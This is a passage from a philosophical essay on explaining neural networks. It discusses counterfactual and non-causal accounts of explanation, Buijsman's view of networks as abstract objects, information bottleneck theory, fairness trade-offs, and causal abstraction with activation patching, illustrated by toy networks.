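They then consider what would have happened if 13 had the factors 2 and 6 as well as 1 and 13. They change multiplication so that 2 × 6 is 13 instead of 12, and otherwise change arithmetic only as much as they must to avoid contradiction. They also keep the correspondence between numbers and years. A 13-year period would then divide into two periods of six years, so predators on two-year and six-year cycles would meet the cicadas more often. A 13-year cycle would no longer be the best way to avoid predators, and the cicadas would not have evolved it.

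Some such statements are still false under this method. One is that if 12 had also had the factors 5 and 7, the cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles. Those extra factors would have made a 12-year cycle even worse than it is, but 13 would have remained a good choice.

The standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, rules out this distinction. Roughly, he counts "if A had been true, B would have been true" as true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in those most similar to ours. In no possible world does 13 have the factors 2 and 6, so any statement about what would have followed if it did is trivially true, including that the cicadas would have been just the same.

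In later work, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley avoid this by adding *impossible worlds*, which represent ways things could not have been. Under their truth condition, as Buijsman quotes it, the counterfactual is true if some world where A and B both hold is closer to ours than any world where A holds and B does not. The worlds compared can be possible or impossible, and closer worlds are those more similar to ours.

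A common objection is that changing any part of arithmetic destroys the rest. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 12 would equal 13, so 0 would equal 1 and all numbers would be identical. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument holds too much of actual arithmetic fixed. Similarly, if John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, it would not follow that blue is green.

Another objection is that nobody can coherently suppose something impossible, or that people who try are only imagining a change in what words mean. Baron and colleagues respond with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians consider what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false, although one of the two is impossible. They don't seem to be imagining a change in language in either case. This is a persuasive reply about what people can suppose,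 but it leaves open whether there is a fact about what would have happened.

A further difficulty is that numbers describe many things besides cicadas, including the strength of gravity. If every such correspondence stayed in place, a change to arithmetic might turn the inverse-square law into something like an inverse-cube law. Galaxies would then not form, and there would be no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore keep only the correspondence between numbers and the years in the cicadas' life cycles. They do not try to justify this choice, because they aim to show how to evaluate the counterfactuals on the assumption that the intended ones are true. Their method therefore gives only limited support to the claim that mathematical facts make a difference, since the choice of what to keep fixed determines the answer. *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*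 (Lange 2021) raises further problems for using counterfactuals to say why some proofs explain their theorems.

We can explain exclusive-or without appealing to impossible worlds. The table above shows what happens when the network, the inputs or the task changes. This is more useful than asking what would have happened if the four conditions on a threshold unit had not contradicted one another, since it is unclear which parts of arithmetic would have to change.

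### Dependence in both directions

Without interventions, counterfactual accounts face the flagpole problem again. With the sun at a fixed angle, a shorter pole would have meant a shorter shadow, but a shorter shadow would also have meant a shorter pole. In Woodward's original theory, the shadow does not explain the pole because only changes made by interventions count. Jäntgen points out that the theory without interventions cannot exclude the second counterfactual in this way.

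Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that counterfactual dependence can run both ways even when explanation runs only one way. For example, if Königsberg's bridges had allowed a round trip, their layout would have been different, but the lack of a round trip does not explain the layout. Something else must therefore determine the direction of explanation, and whatever does so in causal explanations may not be available in non-causal ones. Lange argues that several recent accounts fail to meet this challenge, including those of Woodward and of Jansson and Saatsi.

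Jansson and Saatsi identify the direction of explanation by asking which fact determines the other. Having 23 strawberries determines that three children cannot share them equally, but the impossibility of equal sharing does not determine the number of strawberries, which could also be 22 or 25. Similarly, the layout of the bridges determines whether a round trip is possible, but many different layouts rule one out. The test also works for exclusive-or. A single threshold unit cannot compute it, but a network that cannot compute it need not be a single threshold unit, because networks whose hidden units only form weighted sums also fail.

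Jansson and Saatsi's test does not give a direction of explanation when each of two facts determines the other. In the model behind Kleiber's law, having three dimensions implies an exponent of 3/4, and vice versa. Yet nobody would explain why animals are three-dimensional by citing their metabolic rates. The test therefore cannot fully account for explanatory direction, even in the examples that supporters of counterfactual accounts use.

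Lewis's theory of counterfactuals usually makes later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, but it is unclear how it would supply a direction for the impossibility of a round trip through Königsberg. In the case of events, if Suzy had not thrown a rock, the window would not have broken, but if the window had not broken, she would still have thrown the rock, and something would have stopped it from breaking the glass. Jäntgen explains that this result relies on the fact that an event typically leaves many later traces but has few separate sets of earlier conditions that would each have been enough to produce it. The impossibility of a round trip is not an event and leaves no such traces.

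Other replies draw on the laws or the theory behind an explanation. Jansson (2015), in *Explanatory asymmetries*, develops a non-causal kind of dependence from the conditions under which a law applies. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, appeals to what is possible under the laws of the wider theory in which the explanation is given. Jäntgen rejects Woodward's and Lange's solutions and replaces interventions with what she calls quasi-interventions.

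Reutlinger, by contrast, accepts that some non-causal explanations work in both directions, and he counts the bridge explanation as one of them. This removes the problem for those cases, but it means accepting that the lack of a round trip can explain the layout of the bridges.

The direction matters even in the toy network. The formula y = x1 does not show whether x1 determines y or y determines x1. The network's original equations do, if each one determines the value on its left from the values on its right. Setting x1 to 7 makes the output 7, but replacing the last equation with y = 7 leaves x1 at 3.

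## Neural networks as mathematical objects

Buijsman argues that a trained network is a mathematical object and contains no causes. On his view, h2 does not, strictly speaking, cause the toy network's output, even if each equation determines the value on its left. He holds that a network's outputs still depend on its inputs and internal values, and that this dependence can explain the outputs.

### Why a network would contain no causes

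Textbooks usually introduce machine learning as the mathematical problem of fitting a function to pairs of inputs and correct outputs with as little error as possible. Mathematicians have proved that several kinds of neural network can approximate very broad classes of functions. Buijsman concludes that a trained network is primarily a mathematical structure. Someone who asks why it gives a certain output wants to understand the function it approximates, not the electronics that calculate it.

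Buijsman's other argument starts from the fact that networks are software. Colburn called software a "concrete abstraction", because it needs hardware to run on even though programmers think of it as something any machine could run. Buijsman finds it hard to make sense of an object that is both concrete and abstract. He prefers the more recent view of Irmak, Turner and Duncan that software is an abstract artefact. On this view, people create software for a purpose, as they create chairs, but it is not identical with any copy or run. Duncan defines a program as a specification made up of instructions, which must also exist in a form that a physical machine can read.

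Malfunctions are a good reason to distinguish software from its runs. Suppose a computer runs the toy network on the inputs 3 and 5 and prints 4 because of a memory fault. We would say that the computer malfunctioned, not that the network's output for those inputs is 4, because the specification determines whether a run is correct.

If the network is the specification, it contains only values and operations, not causes. Saying that h2 causes the output would be like saying that the 8 in 8 − 5 = 3 causes the 3. Running the network on a computer does involve causes, because one electrical charge in the computer changes another.

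The two arguments do not support quite the same conclusion, and the claim that networks are abstract has better support than the claim that they are mathematical, which Buijsman himself calls only plausible. A mathematical definition alone does not make something a mathematical object, since textbooks describe pendulums with equations too. A function, in the mathematician's sense, only pairs inputs with outputs. The toy network and the one-line network y = x1 give the same output for every input, so they are the same function, although only the toy network has a unit h2. Buijsman accepts that changing an artificial neuron could change the output while the input stays the same, so he needs the network to be a step-by-step specification, which the argument from software provides. But a specification that someone created last year is unlike a number, which nobody created.

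### Interventions without causes

Buijsman describes several kinds of counterfactual dependence in machine learning. An output depends on the input and on the network's internal values. The function the network learns depends on the training data, the training procedure, the starting weights and the arrangement of units. For example, some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The composition of the training data explains why this gap was large instead of small, because the data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces and more representative data considerably reduced the gap.

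Such what-if questions are easier to answer than questions about what would follow if a theorem were false, because a researcher can run the network on another input or retrain it on other data. In Buijsman's view, the physical run is a way to learn about the abstract network, and its results are correct as long as nothing malfunctions.

To count as interventions, these changes should meet Woodward's four conditions. The conditions concern an intervention I on a variable X, used to test whether X causes Y. The table applies them to overwriting h2 with 9 on the input (3, 5), where X is h2 and Y is the output.

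| Woodward's condition | Counterpart in the toy network |
|---|---|
| I causes X | In the alternative case, h2 is 9 instead of 5 |
| I works as a switch, so that X no longer depends on its other causes | h2 is 9 whatever value x2 has |
| I affects Y only through X | h1 stays at 8, so the output changes only because h2 does |
| I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X | The choice of 9 has nothing to do with x1, which reaches the output through h1 |

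Buijsman argues that changes to a machine learning system can meet every condition once counterfactual dependence replaces causation. A change to the input can affect the output only through the function, and a change to the training data can alter that function only through the training procedure. To meet the statistical condition, the researcher must make sure that the change is unrelated to other parts of the system.

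The toy network shows what happens without that care. Suppose a researcher always overwrites h2 with the current value of x1. On the input (3, 5), h1 is 8 and h2 becomes 3, so the output is 5. On the input (4, 5), h1 is 9 and h2 becomes 4, so the output is again 5. Since the output stayed the same when h2 changed from 3 to 4, she might conclude that h2 makes no difference. But x1 changed h1 by the same amount, which hid the effect of h2. The mistake is the same whether or not we call the dependence causal.

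This result would let researchers keep their methods. Many describe networks with structural equations, the kind used in causal models, and present the results as causal. On Buijsman's account, the equations are legitimate but describe non-causal dependences.

Buijsman also considers theories of explanation that do not begin with what-if questions. Frans and Weber developed a mechanistic account of mathematical proofs, but they had to replace the activities in a mechanism with difference-makers, which makes the account similar to Woodward's. A unificationist account differs more, because it explains outputs by bringing many input-output pairs under one pattern of argument and need not identify what would have changed the outputs. The formula y = x1 would do well by that standard. Buijsman leaves this option open, though he notes recent criticism of unificationism about mathematical explanation.

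### From the output back to the input

Woodward states his conditions in terms of routes from one variable to another, which presupposes that dependence has a direction. Buijsman's account has no causation to provide that direction, so it faces the same problem as other counterfactual accounts.

Baron and colleagues, like Jansson and Saatsi, propose that the backward counterfactuals are indeterminate. In the toy network, changing x1 from 3 to 4 gives an output of 4. But if the output had been 4, the input could have been (4, 5), (4, 0) or (4, 9), so there seems to be no single true answer about what the input would have been.

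Buijsman replies that engineers have built tools to find such an answer. A bank, for example, might want to tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Given a measure of distance between inputs, these tools search for the closest input with the desired output. For the toy network at (3, 5) and a desired output of 4, the closest input by ordinary distance is (4, 5). By this measure, if the output had been 4, x1 would have been 4 and x2 would still have been 5. Lange, too, had argued that the indeterminacy disappears once someone describes the situation in enough detail.

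The two directions still differ here, because the forward counterfactual needs only the network's equations, whereas the backward one also needs a measure of distance, and a different measure might select a different input. Buijsman grants that realistic measures are hard to construct but thinks this does not affect the principle. A simpler case supports him. If a network calculates y = 2x, the input and the output determine each other, as the dimensions and the exponent do in the model behind Kleiber's law, so neither direction needs a measure of distance.

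The same problem arises for training. Researchers have found ways to infer facts about a network's training data from its behaviour. Buijsman expects that someone who knew the starting weights, the training procedure and the final network exactly could recover the data. Yet the data explain the network's behaviour, not the other way round.

### Direction from the order of execution

Buijsman's solution can be used for software but not for most of mathematics, because a program has an order of execution. The data must exist before training starts, training comes before use, and during use the computer works from input to output. A value in the first line of code cannot depend on a value in the last line. Changing the output by hand during a run does not change the input.

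Training is not an exception if each step has its own variables. Outputs do affect weights during training, because the procedure compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and then adjusts the weights. But the output at step 1 affects the weights at step 2, not those at step 1. Buijsman makes a similar qualification for programs that repeat their own instructions.

Order in time is not enough. A program might calculate h1 on one line and h2 on the next, even though h2 does not depend on h1 and swapping the lines would not change either value. What matters is that some instructions use the results of others. Buijsman refers to this when he says that a run determines one value by using another.

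But it is doubtful that "using" has a direction without causes. In the network that calculates y = 2x, the equation is equivalent to x = y / 2. A function goes from inputs to outputs by definition, but the inverse is also a function, and mathematics gives no reason to treat one as the network and the other as a way of working backwards. We treat y = 2x as the network because machines running it receive x and produce y, which is a fact about what causes what in those machines.

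Buijsman acknowledges this dependence on causes, writing that we can "rely on the asymmetry of causation" in the concrete implementations. His position is consistent, since an abstract network can be non-causal even though the machines that run it are causal. But his account depends on causation more than it first appears to. Craver and Povich said that ordinary facts about the world supply the direction of explanation in Lange's examples, and Buijsman's solution confirms this for networks.

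### The information bottleneck

Some explanations of machine learning do not concern a particular output or network. Buijsman reads two of them as explanations by constraint. One addresses why large networks do not overfit, that is, memorise their training examples and then fail on new ones. Networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples have room to memorise them all, yet many do well on new data. Räz says the question of why has several promising answers but no satisfactory one.

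The *information bottleneck* theory, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied to deep networks, offers an answer. It uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the input, Y the correct output and T the activations of a layer, the theory describes learning as a search for the T that maximises

I(T; Y) − (1/β) × I(X; T).

The term I(T; Y) rewards a layer for information about the correct output, while I(X; T) penalizes it for all the information it retains about the input, and β sets the balance. According to the theory, the compression phase, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed later in training, removes details that would lead to overfitting. Buijsman sees the trade-off as a constraint because every learning method faces it. He also sees a counterfactual explanation, namely that the networks would have overfitted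 much more without the compression phase.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence against the counterfactual. Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found the compression phase again. The network's units used the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a common alternative that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, information about the input rose throughout training in the ReLU layers. They saw the same contrast in larger networks that classified handwritten digits. They also found that compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to do well on new data.

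They traced the difference to how researchers measure information. In a network with continuous activations and no added noise, the mutual information between input and activations is generally infinite. To get a finite number, researchers sort activations into bins, such as 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. If a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 1 and applies tanh, the inputs 0.5 and 1 give activations of about 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. With a weight of 10, both activations are above 0.999 and share a bin. The measured information can therefore fall as the weights grow during training. With ReLU instead of tanh, a weight of 10 gives activations of 5 and 10, which remain far apart. The network doesn't use the bins in its calculation, so it is unclear why this kind of compression should affect its performance.

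Later results are mixed, and several recent works review them. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Gabrié and colleagues that ReLU networks can compress when the input includes irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues had also found that networks lose irrelevant information, but while fitting the data rather than in a later phase. In *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) still defend the two phases, partly because good performance on new data also arrives late in other training phenomena. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that the evidence as a whole undermines the bottleneck as a causal explanation.

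*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) revises the theory instead, using a measure based on *synergy*, the information that inputs give only in combination. The standard example is exclusive-or. When all four input pairs are equally likely, neither input alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it. In tests with five activation functions, including tanh and ReLU, the original measure showed compression only for tanh, while the new one showed it for all five. These results support a successor to the original theory, not the original itself, because the quantity that falls is different.

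Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, treat it as an open question which kind of compression, if any, explains success on new data. They cite an example in which a network memorises its training set and still counts as compressed by the original criterion. Kawaguchi and colleagues fixed this by adding a term for how much the learned representation depends on the training set. Yang and colleagues propose another measure, the difference between two code lengths for the training labels. The first is the length when the labels are encoded in stages, each time with a network trained only on the earlier examples, and the second is the length when they are encoded with the fully trained network. On two image datasets, this difference had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The measure is therefore a good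 predictor of the gap, but the correlation does not show that changing the measure would change the gap.

Buijsman presents the information bottleneck only as a possible explanation, and it is now a poor example of an established one. The trade-off is still a mathematical limit on what any representation can achieve, but the limit cannot explain why networks come close to it. Explaining this requires a claim about what training does, and the claim that training includes a compression phase does not hold in general.

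### Three measures of fairness

The theorem about fairness is a safer example. In Buijsman's version, the three measures are equal rates of positive predictions, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. A short calculation shows why two groups cannot generally have all three. Suppose a test flags a fraction t of the people who carry a disease and a fraction f of those who do not, and that t and f are the same for both groups. If a fraction p of a group are carriers, the test flags this share of the group:

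f + (t − f) × p

Suppose a test flags 80% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. It flags 45% of people in a group where half are carriers, and 24% in a group where a fifth are. These shares would be equal only if both groups had the same proportion of carriers, or if the test flagged carriers and non-carriers at the same rate.

The example that Buijsman quotes from Kleinberg and colleagues is also about carriers of a disease, but instead of equal rates of positive predictions, it requires that the estimated probabilities not be systematically too high or too low for either group. It also shows that unequal base rates force a trade-off.

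This explains why engineers who improve a system by one measure often find that it does worse by another. It also identifies a difference-maker, because the conflict would disappear if the disease were equally common in both groups. Buijsman says that the situation would presumably have been different without the constraint, but we don't need to imagine that the theorem is false, because we can imagine different base rates instead.

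The order of execution cannot give this explanation a direction, because the theorem applies to any predictor, including a doctor or a printed table, and does not refer to a procedure with earlier and later steps. The three measures have no order among themselves either. If the base rates differ and the predictor is informative, equal true positive and true negative rates imply unequal rates of positive predictions. Under the same conditions, equal rates of positive predictions and equal true positive rates imply unequal true negative rates.

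A reversed version shows that an explanation still needs some direction. If an informative test satisfies all three measures, then the disease must be equally common in both groups. But biology and circumstances, not the test's fairness, explain why it is equally common, and they would do so even if nobody had designed a test.

The bottleneck account's mathematical limit has no order of execution, but its two phases of training do, and compression would come before the network's final performance. That order could therefore give a direction to the claim about phases, the part of the account that later experiments have challenged.

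### More than one source of direction

Buijsman accepts that explanations of machine learning get their direction from different sources. An explanation of an output gets its direction from the order of execution, but an explanation by constraint must get it from something else, which he does not specify. Lange had already suggested the same about non-causal explanations in general.

A more uniform answer would appeal to *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it true. Inputs could then be said to ground outputs, and mathematical facts to ground the impossibility of meeting all three fairness measures. Buijsman considers a version by Poggiolesi and Genco in which simpler concepts ground more complex ones, so A can help to explain "A and B", but not the reverse. However, a network's output need not be more complex than its input. For example, a network might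 estimate a person's age from a photograph, and age is a simpler concept than most of what the photograph shows. Buijsman concludes that treating both kinds of explanation as grounding would only hide the difference between them.

His pluralism is reasonable given the examples, but it lacks an account of where constraint explanations get their direction, so it gives us no way to recognise a reversed one.

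### Explaining the running machine

The opposing view is that people want to explain a running system, which does contain causes. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, discuss an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. They apply Salmon's theory of causal explanation, in which processes such as sound waves carry changes from place to place and interact when they meet. They count feeding in the mammogram and carrying out each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. They also allow mechanistic explanations at the level of the hardware's circuits, but think researchers can normally take the hardware for granted and stop at the network's units and layers, unless a classification seems to depend on lower-level details.

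Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, agrees with Buijsman. He calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical", because units pass each other numbers, not physical quantities. The hardware does contain causes, but he claims that nobody could match them to the network's mathematical operations, partly because each run may use different physical components. The claim that nobody could match them seems too strong, because software that overwrites h2 during a run must keep track of where in memory h2's value is stored, even if the location differs between runs.

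Buijsman's earlier view was closer to that of Erasmus and colleagues. In 2022 he applied Woodward's causal theory directly to machine learning. On that account, the direction of explanation follows the algorithm, even when causation in the outside world runs the other way. If a program calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's answer, although the pole causes the shadow. His newer account keeps this result and most of the what-if questions, but it relies on a different kind of dependence, so something else must give that dependence a direction.

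For a machine that works properly, both views therefore give the same answers about what would change an output, but they differ over malfunctions. If a fault changes the stored value of h2 from 5 to 9, the machine prints −1, and someone explaining the running system can cite the fault. For Buijsman, the network's output on (3, 5) is still 3. But a researcher who overwrites h2 with 9 makes the same physical change on purpose and treats the result as information about the network. Buijsman can allow this if the altered run correctly carries out a modified specification, in which h2 = 9 replaces h2 = x2. He then needs to say why the modified network's behaviour helps to explain the original network. The answer is simpler on the causal view, because the researcher has changed one part of a machine and observed the effect.

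## Neural networks as causal systems

On the causal view, overwriting h2 in the toy network is an experiment on a cause. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and their co-authors have developed this view in detail using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple procedure, such as a short program, correctly describes what happens inside a network.

### Computation as a causal process

A computational explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by the computation the system carries out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat it as a kind of causal explanation in Woodward's sense. It identifies causal difference-makers, lets us answer what-if questions and shows how someone could, at least in principle, control the outcome. Unlike other causal explanations, it cites causes picked out by a computational model, such as a program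 or a circuit.

Geiger and colleagues mostly assume this rather than argue for it, but they point out that people already treat computations as causal. Programmers look for the variable that caused an error, and Alan Turing's analysis of computation was convincing partly because it described a machine whose states make it read and write symbols. Geiger and colleagues cite Piccinini, and Rusanen and Lappi, as explicitly denying that computational explanation is causal. Buijsman denies that networks contain causes at all.

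The theory also suggests a reply to Páez, who claimed that nobody could match a network's operations to causes in the hardware. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions a causal model of hardware that operates on bits of memory, and a less detailed but still exact model of the code that the hardware runs. It also cites earlier work by Rubenstein and colleagues showing that such relations between levels can be chained. If the network correctly describes the hardware, and a simple circuit correctly describes the network, then the circuit correctly describes the hardware too. Someone still has to show that the network correctly describes the hardware, but that is an ordinary engineering task.

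### When a simple model describes a network

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its *parents*, the variables it directly depends on. The toy network is a causal model with five variables. Its inputs have no parents, so their functions are constants, which a researcher overwrites to run the network on a particular input.

Nothing in this definition requires the variables to be physical, so it does not settle Buijsman's dispute with Geiger and colleagues.

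Every neural network is already a causal model, with one variable for each unit, but it is usually too large to understand. Researchers therefore look for a smaller causal model, and the theory gives the conditions that model must meet to describe the network correctly.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the simple model H, for high-level. Two translations connect them. One, written τ, turns the values of the network's variables into values of the simple model's variables. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. H is a causal abstraction of L under these translations if every intervention i that ω covers satisfies

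τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

"Run" stands for the values that all the variables take once the calculation is complete. The equation means that a researcher must get the same answer about an intervention's effect whether she intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result, or translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model.

The formula y = x1 from the toy network meets this condition. Geiger, Potts and Icard observe in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) that a causal model with two variables, an input that causes an output, can represent any input-output behaviour. Here the two variables are x1 and y, and the translation ignores x2, h1 and h2. Setting x1 to 7 gives an output of 7 in both the network and the two-variable model.

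The formula passes because it makes few predictions. It has no variable for h2, so it does not predict what happens when someone overwrites h2 with 9. Adding a variable to the simple model adds interventions whose effects the model must predict, so a more detailed model can be wrong in more ways.

### A network that compares two pairs of bits

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a circuit that takes four bits, x1 to x4, and computes whether x1 and x2 have the same relation, equal or unequal, as x3 and x4. The variable P1 is 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise, and P2 is 1 if x3 = x4 and 0 otherwise. The output C is 1 if P1 = P2 and 0 otherwise. For example, C is 1 on (0, 0, 1, 1), where the bits are equal in both pairs, and on (1, 0, 0, 1), where they differ in both. C is 0 on (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the second pair has equal bits. Psychologists use a version of this task with shapes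 to study abstract thought in children and animals.

The example network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The numbers in front of the variables are the weights.

First hidden layer:

u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)

u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Second hidden layer:

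v1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − u3 − u4)

v2 = ReLU(u3 + u4 − u1 − u2)

v3 = ReLU(u1 + u2)

v4 = ReLU(u3 + u4)

Output:

y = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 0.99 × v3 − 0.99 × v4)

The network's answer is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is above 0. The sum u1 + u2 is the size of the difference between x1 and x2, so for bits it is 0 when the first pair agrees and 1 when it differs. The sum u3 + u4 does the same for the second pair. Four cases cover all 16 possible inputs:

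| Pairs | u1 + u2 | u3 + u4 | v1, v2, v3, v4 | Total before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second agrees | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Only the first agrees | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both differ | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 1 |

The minus signs on the last two weights matter because with +0.99 in place of −0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer, 0. For bits, setting both weights to any number above −1 and up to 0 would work. A number close to −1 is useful for other inputs, where the two pairs can differ by unequal amounts. If the differences are 3 and 1, the total is 2 − 0.99 × 4 = −1.96, so the network gives the right answer. A larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, which compares shapes, subtracts the two differences in the same way.

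To translate the network into the circuit, Geiger and colleagues group u1 and u2 as P1, which is 1 when the two units are equal. They group u3 and u4 as P2 in the same way, and match the network's inputs and answer directly to the circuit's. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

*Causal Abstraction* shows that every translation of this kind consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. In the example, the last operation merges the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), since both mean that the bits in the first pair differ. The paper compares merging values to a case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, changing the first pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes both bits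 but not the answer. The difference-maker is whether the two bits agree, not which is larger. Strevens's procedure has a similar result, since it also replaces exact values with weaker statements that still suffice.

### Patching one comparison

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, sets an internal variable to the value it has on another input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) but sets u1 to 1 and u2 to 0, their values on (1, 0, 0, 0). The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets P1 to 0.

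| Run | u1, u2, u3, u4 | y | Network's answer | P1, P2 | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) with the first pair's units patched | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both models change their answer from 1 to 0, as the condition requires. The network is small enough that nobody needs to try every patch. Whatever inputs the patched values come from, each pair's units will indicate that the pair either agrees or differs, and the table of four cases covers every combination. The table therefore proves that the circuit describes the network under all these interventions. A proof can establish difference-makers as long as it covers what happens when someone overwrites the internal units.

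Other interventions have no clear counterpart in the circuit. Averaged over the 16 inputs, u1 and u2 are both 0.25. An ablation that sets them to their averages makes them equal, which counts as agreement under the translation rule, but their sum is then 0.5, and the network treats the first pair as different. With the second pair in agreement, for example, y is 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the answer is 0. No input of bits makes u1 and u2 both 0.25. Geiger and colleagues restrict the interventions for this kind of abstraction to internal values that inputs can produce, which excludes the averages. The restriction is reasonable, but it means the circuit does not predict the result of every ablation a researcher might run.

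### What this adds to matching outputs

The patched network reaches the same internal state as an ordinary run on (1, 0, 0, 0), so the experiment may seem to add nothing to running the network on more inputs. What it adds is information about which units the answer depends on. Suppose the first hidden layer had two spare units:

u5 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

u6 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose also that the second hidden layer used u5 and u6 in place of u1 and u2. The outputs would be the same on every input, and u1 and u2 would still show whether the first pair agreed. But patching u1 and u2 would leave the answer at 1, not change it to 0 as the circuit predicts. This would refute the claim that u1 and u2 play the part of P1, but not the circuit itself, since patching u5 and u6 would give the predicted result.

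*Causal Abstraction* describes a score for such tests, *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. If a researcher always takes the patched values from the same input she is running, the patch changes nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy on inputs and outputs. Suppose instead that she patches u1 and u2 in the network with spare units, choosing the input she runs and the input that supplies the patched values at random from the 16. The circuit's prediction is right only when the first pair agrees in both inputs or differs in both, which happens half the time. The network therefore scores 100% on ordinary accuracy and 50% on these interventions.

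Geiger, Potts and Icard make a related criticism of two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Both fit a simpler model to a network's outputs near a given input. The simpler model may predict those outputs well, but it has no connection to the network's internal structure, so two networks that behave alike get the same explanation even if they work differently. This is a drawback only if the question is about the network's internals. Someone who wants to know which change to a loan application would alter the decision may need only the outputs.

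Patching also helps establish what an activation represents. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from Harding: the activation carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activation can misrepresent the property. In the original network, u1 and u2 meet all three. They carry information about whether the first pair of bits agrees, the answer depends on them, and after the patch they indicate that the bits differ although both are 0. In the network with spare units, they still carry this information but fail the second criterion, because the network does not use it.

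### A causal science of mathematical objects

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* combines the causal view with a claim similar to Buijsman's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks mathematical objects, specifically deterministic functions, but they class interpretability as a natural science because its researchers mainly run experiments instead of proving theorems. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics that describes what they observe, interpretability researchers start with a complete mathematical description and use experiments to understand it.

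They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation concerns the network itself, not a larger system that adds prompting strategies, search tools or other programs.
- *Ontic*: it cites things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
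- *Causal-mechanistic*: it leaves no gaps between cause and effect. "All metals expand when heated" gives a law but no mechanism, whereas "the atoms vibrate more and move further apart" gives a mechanism.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show that it is wrong.

By this definition, a formula that only covers a network's outputs is not a mechanistic explanation, for the same reason that the law about metals is not. The proof that no single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or would not count either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition limits what the field studies, but they do not conclude that other ways of explaining a network are useless.

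The definition does not fit easily with their claim that networks are abstract mathematical objects, not physical ones. They write that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities, but an activation in an abstract function cannot be a physical entity. Their position is consistent if "ontic" only means "real", or if the explanation concerns a network running on a computer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a network. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations, over some range of inputs. A researcher who explained the bit network by saying that it counts the 1s and checks whether the total is even would predict every output correctly. But the explanation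 would be explanatorily unfaithful, since no layer computes the total.

Matching activations is not enough to identify causes. In the network with spare units, someone could give the correct activation for every unit on every input while wrongly claiming that the second hidden layer uses the idle units u1 and u2. This explanation would fully meet the formal definition of explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later say that a faithful explanation must also match the network's causal structure at each stage. That requirement would exclude the mistake, and interchange interventions can test whether an explanation meets it.

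The two standards also differ in how much detail they require. The circuit has no variable for the second hidden layer. Causal abstraction allows this omission, but explanatory faithfulness requires a match at each layer, so the circuit is incomplete by that standard.

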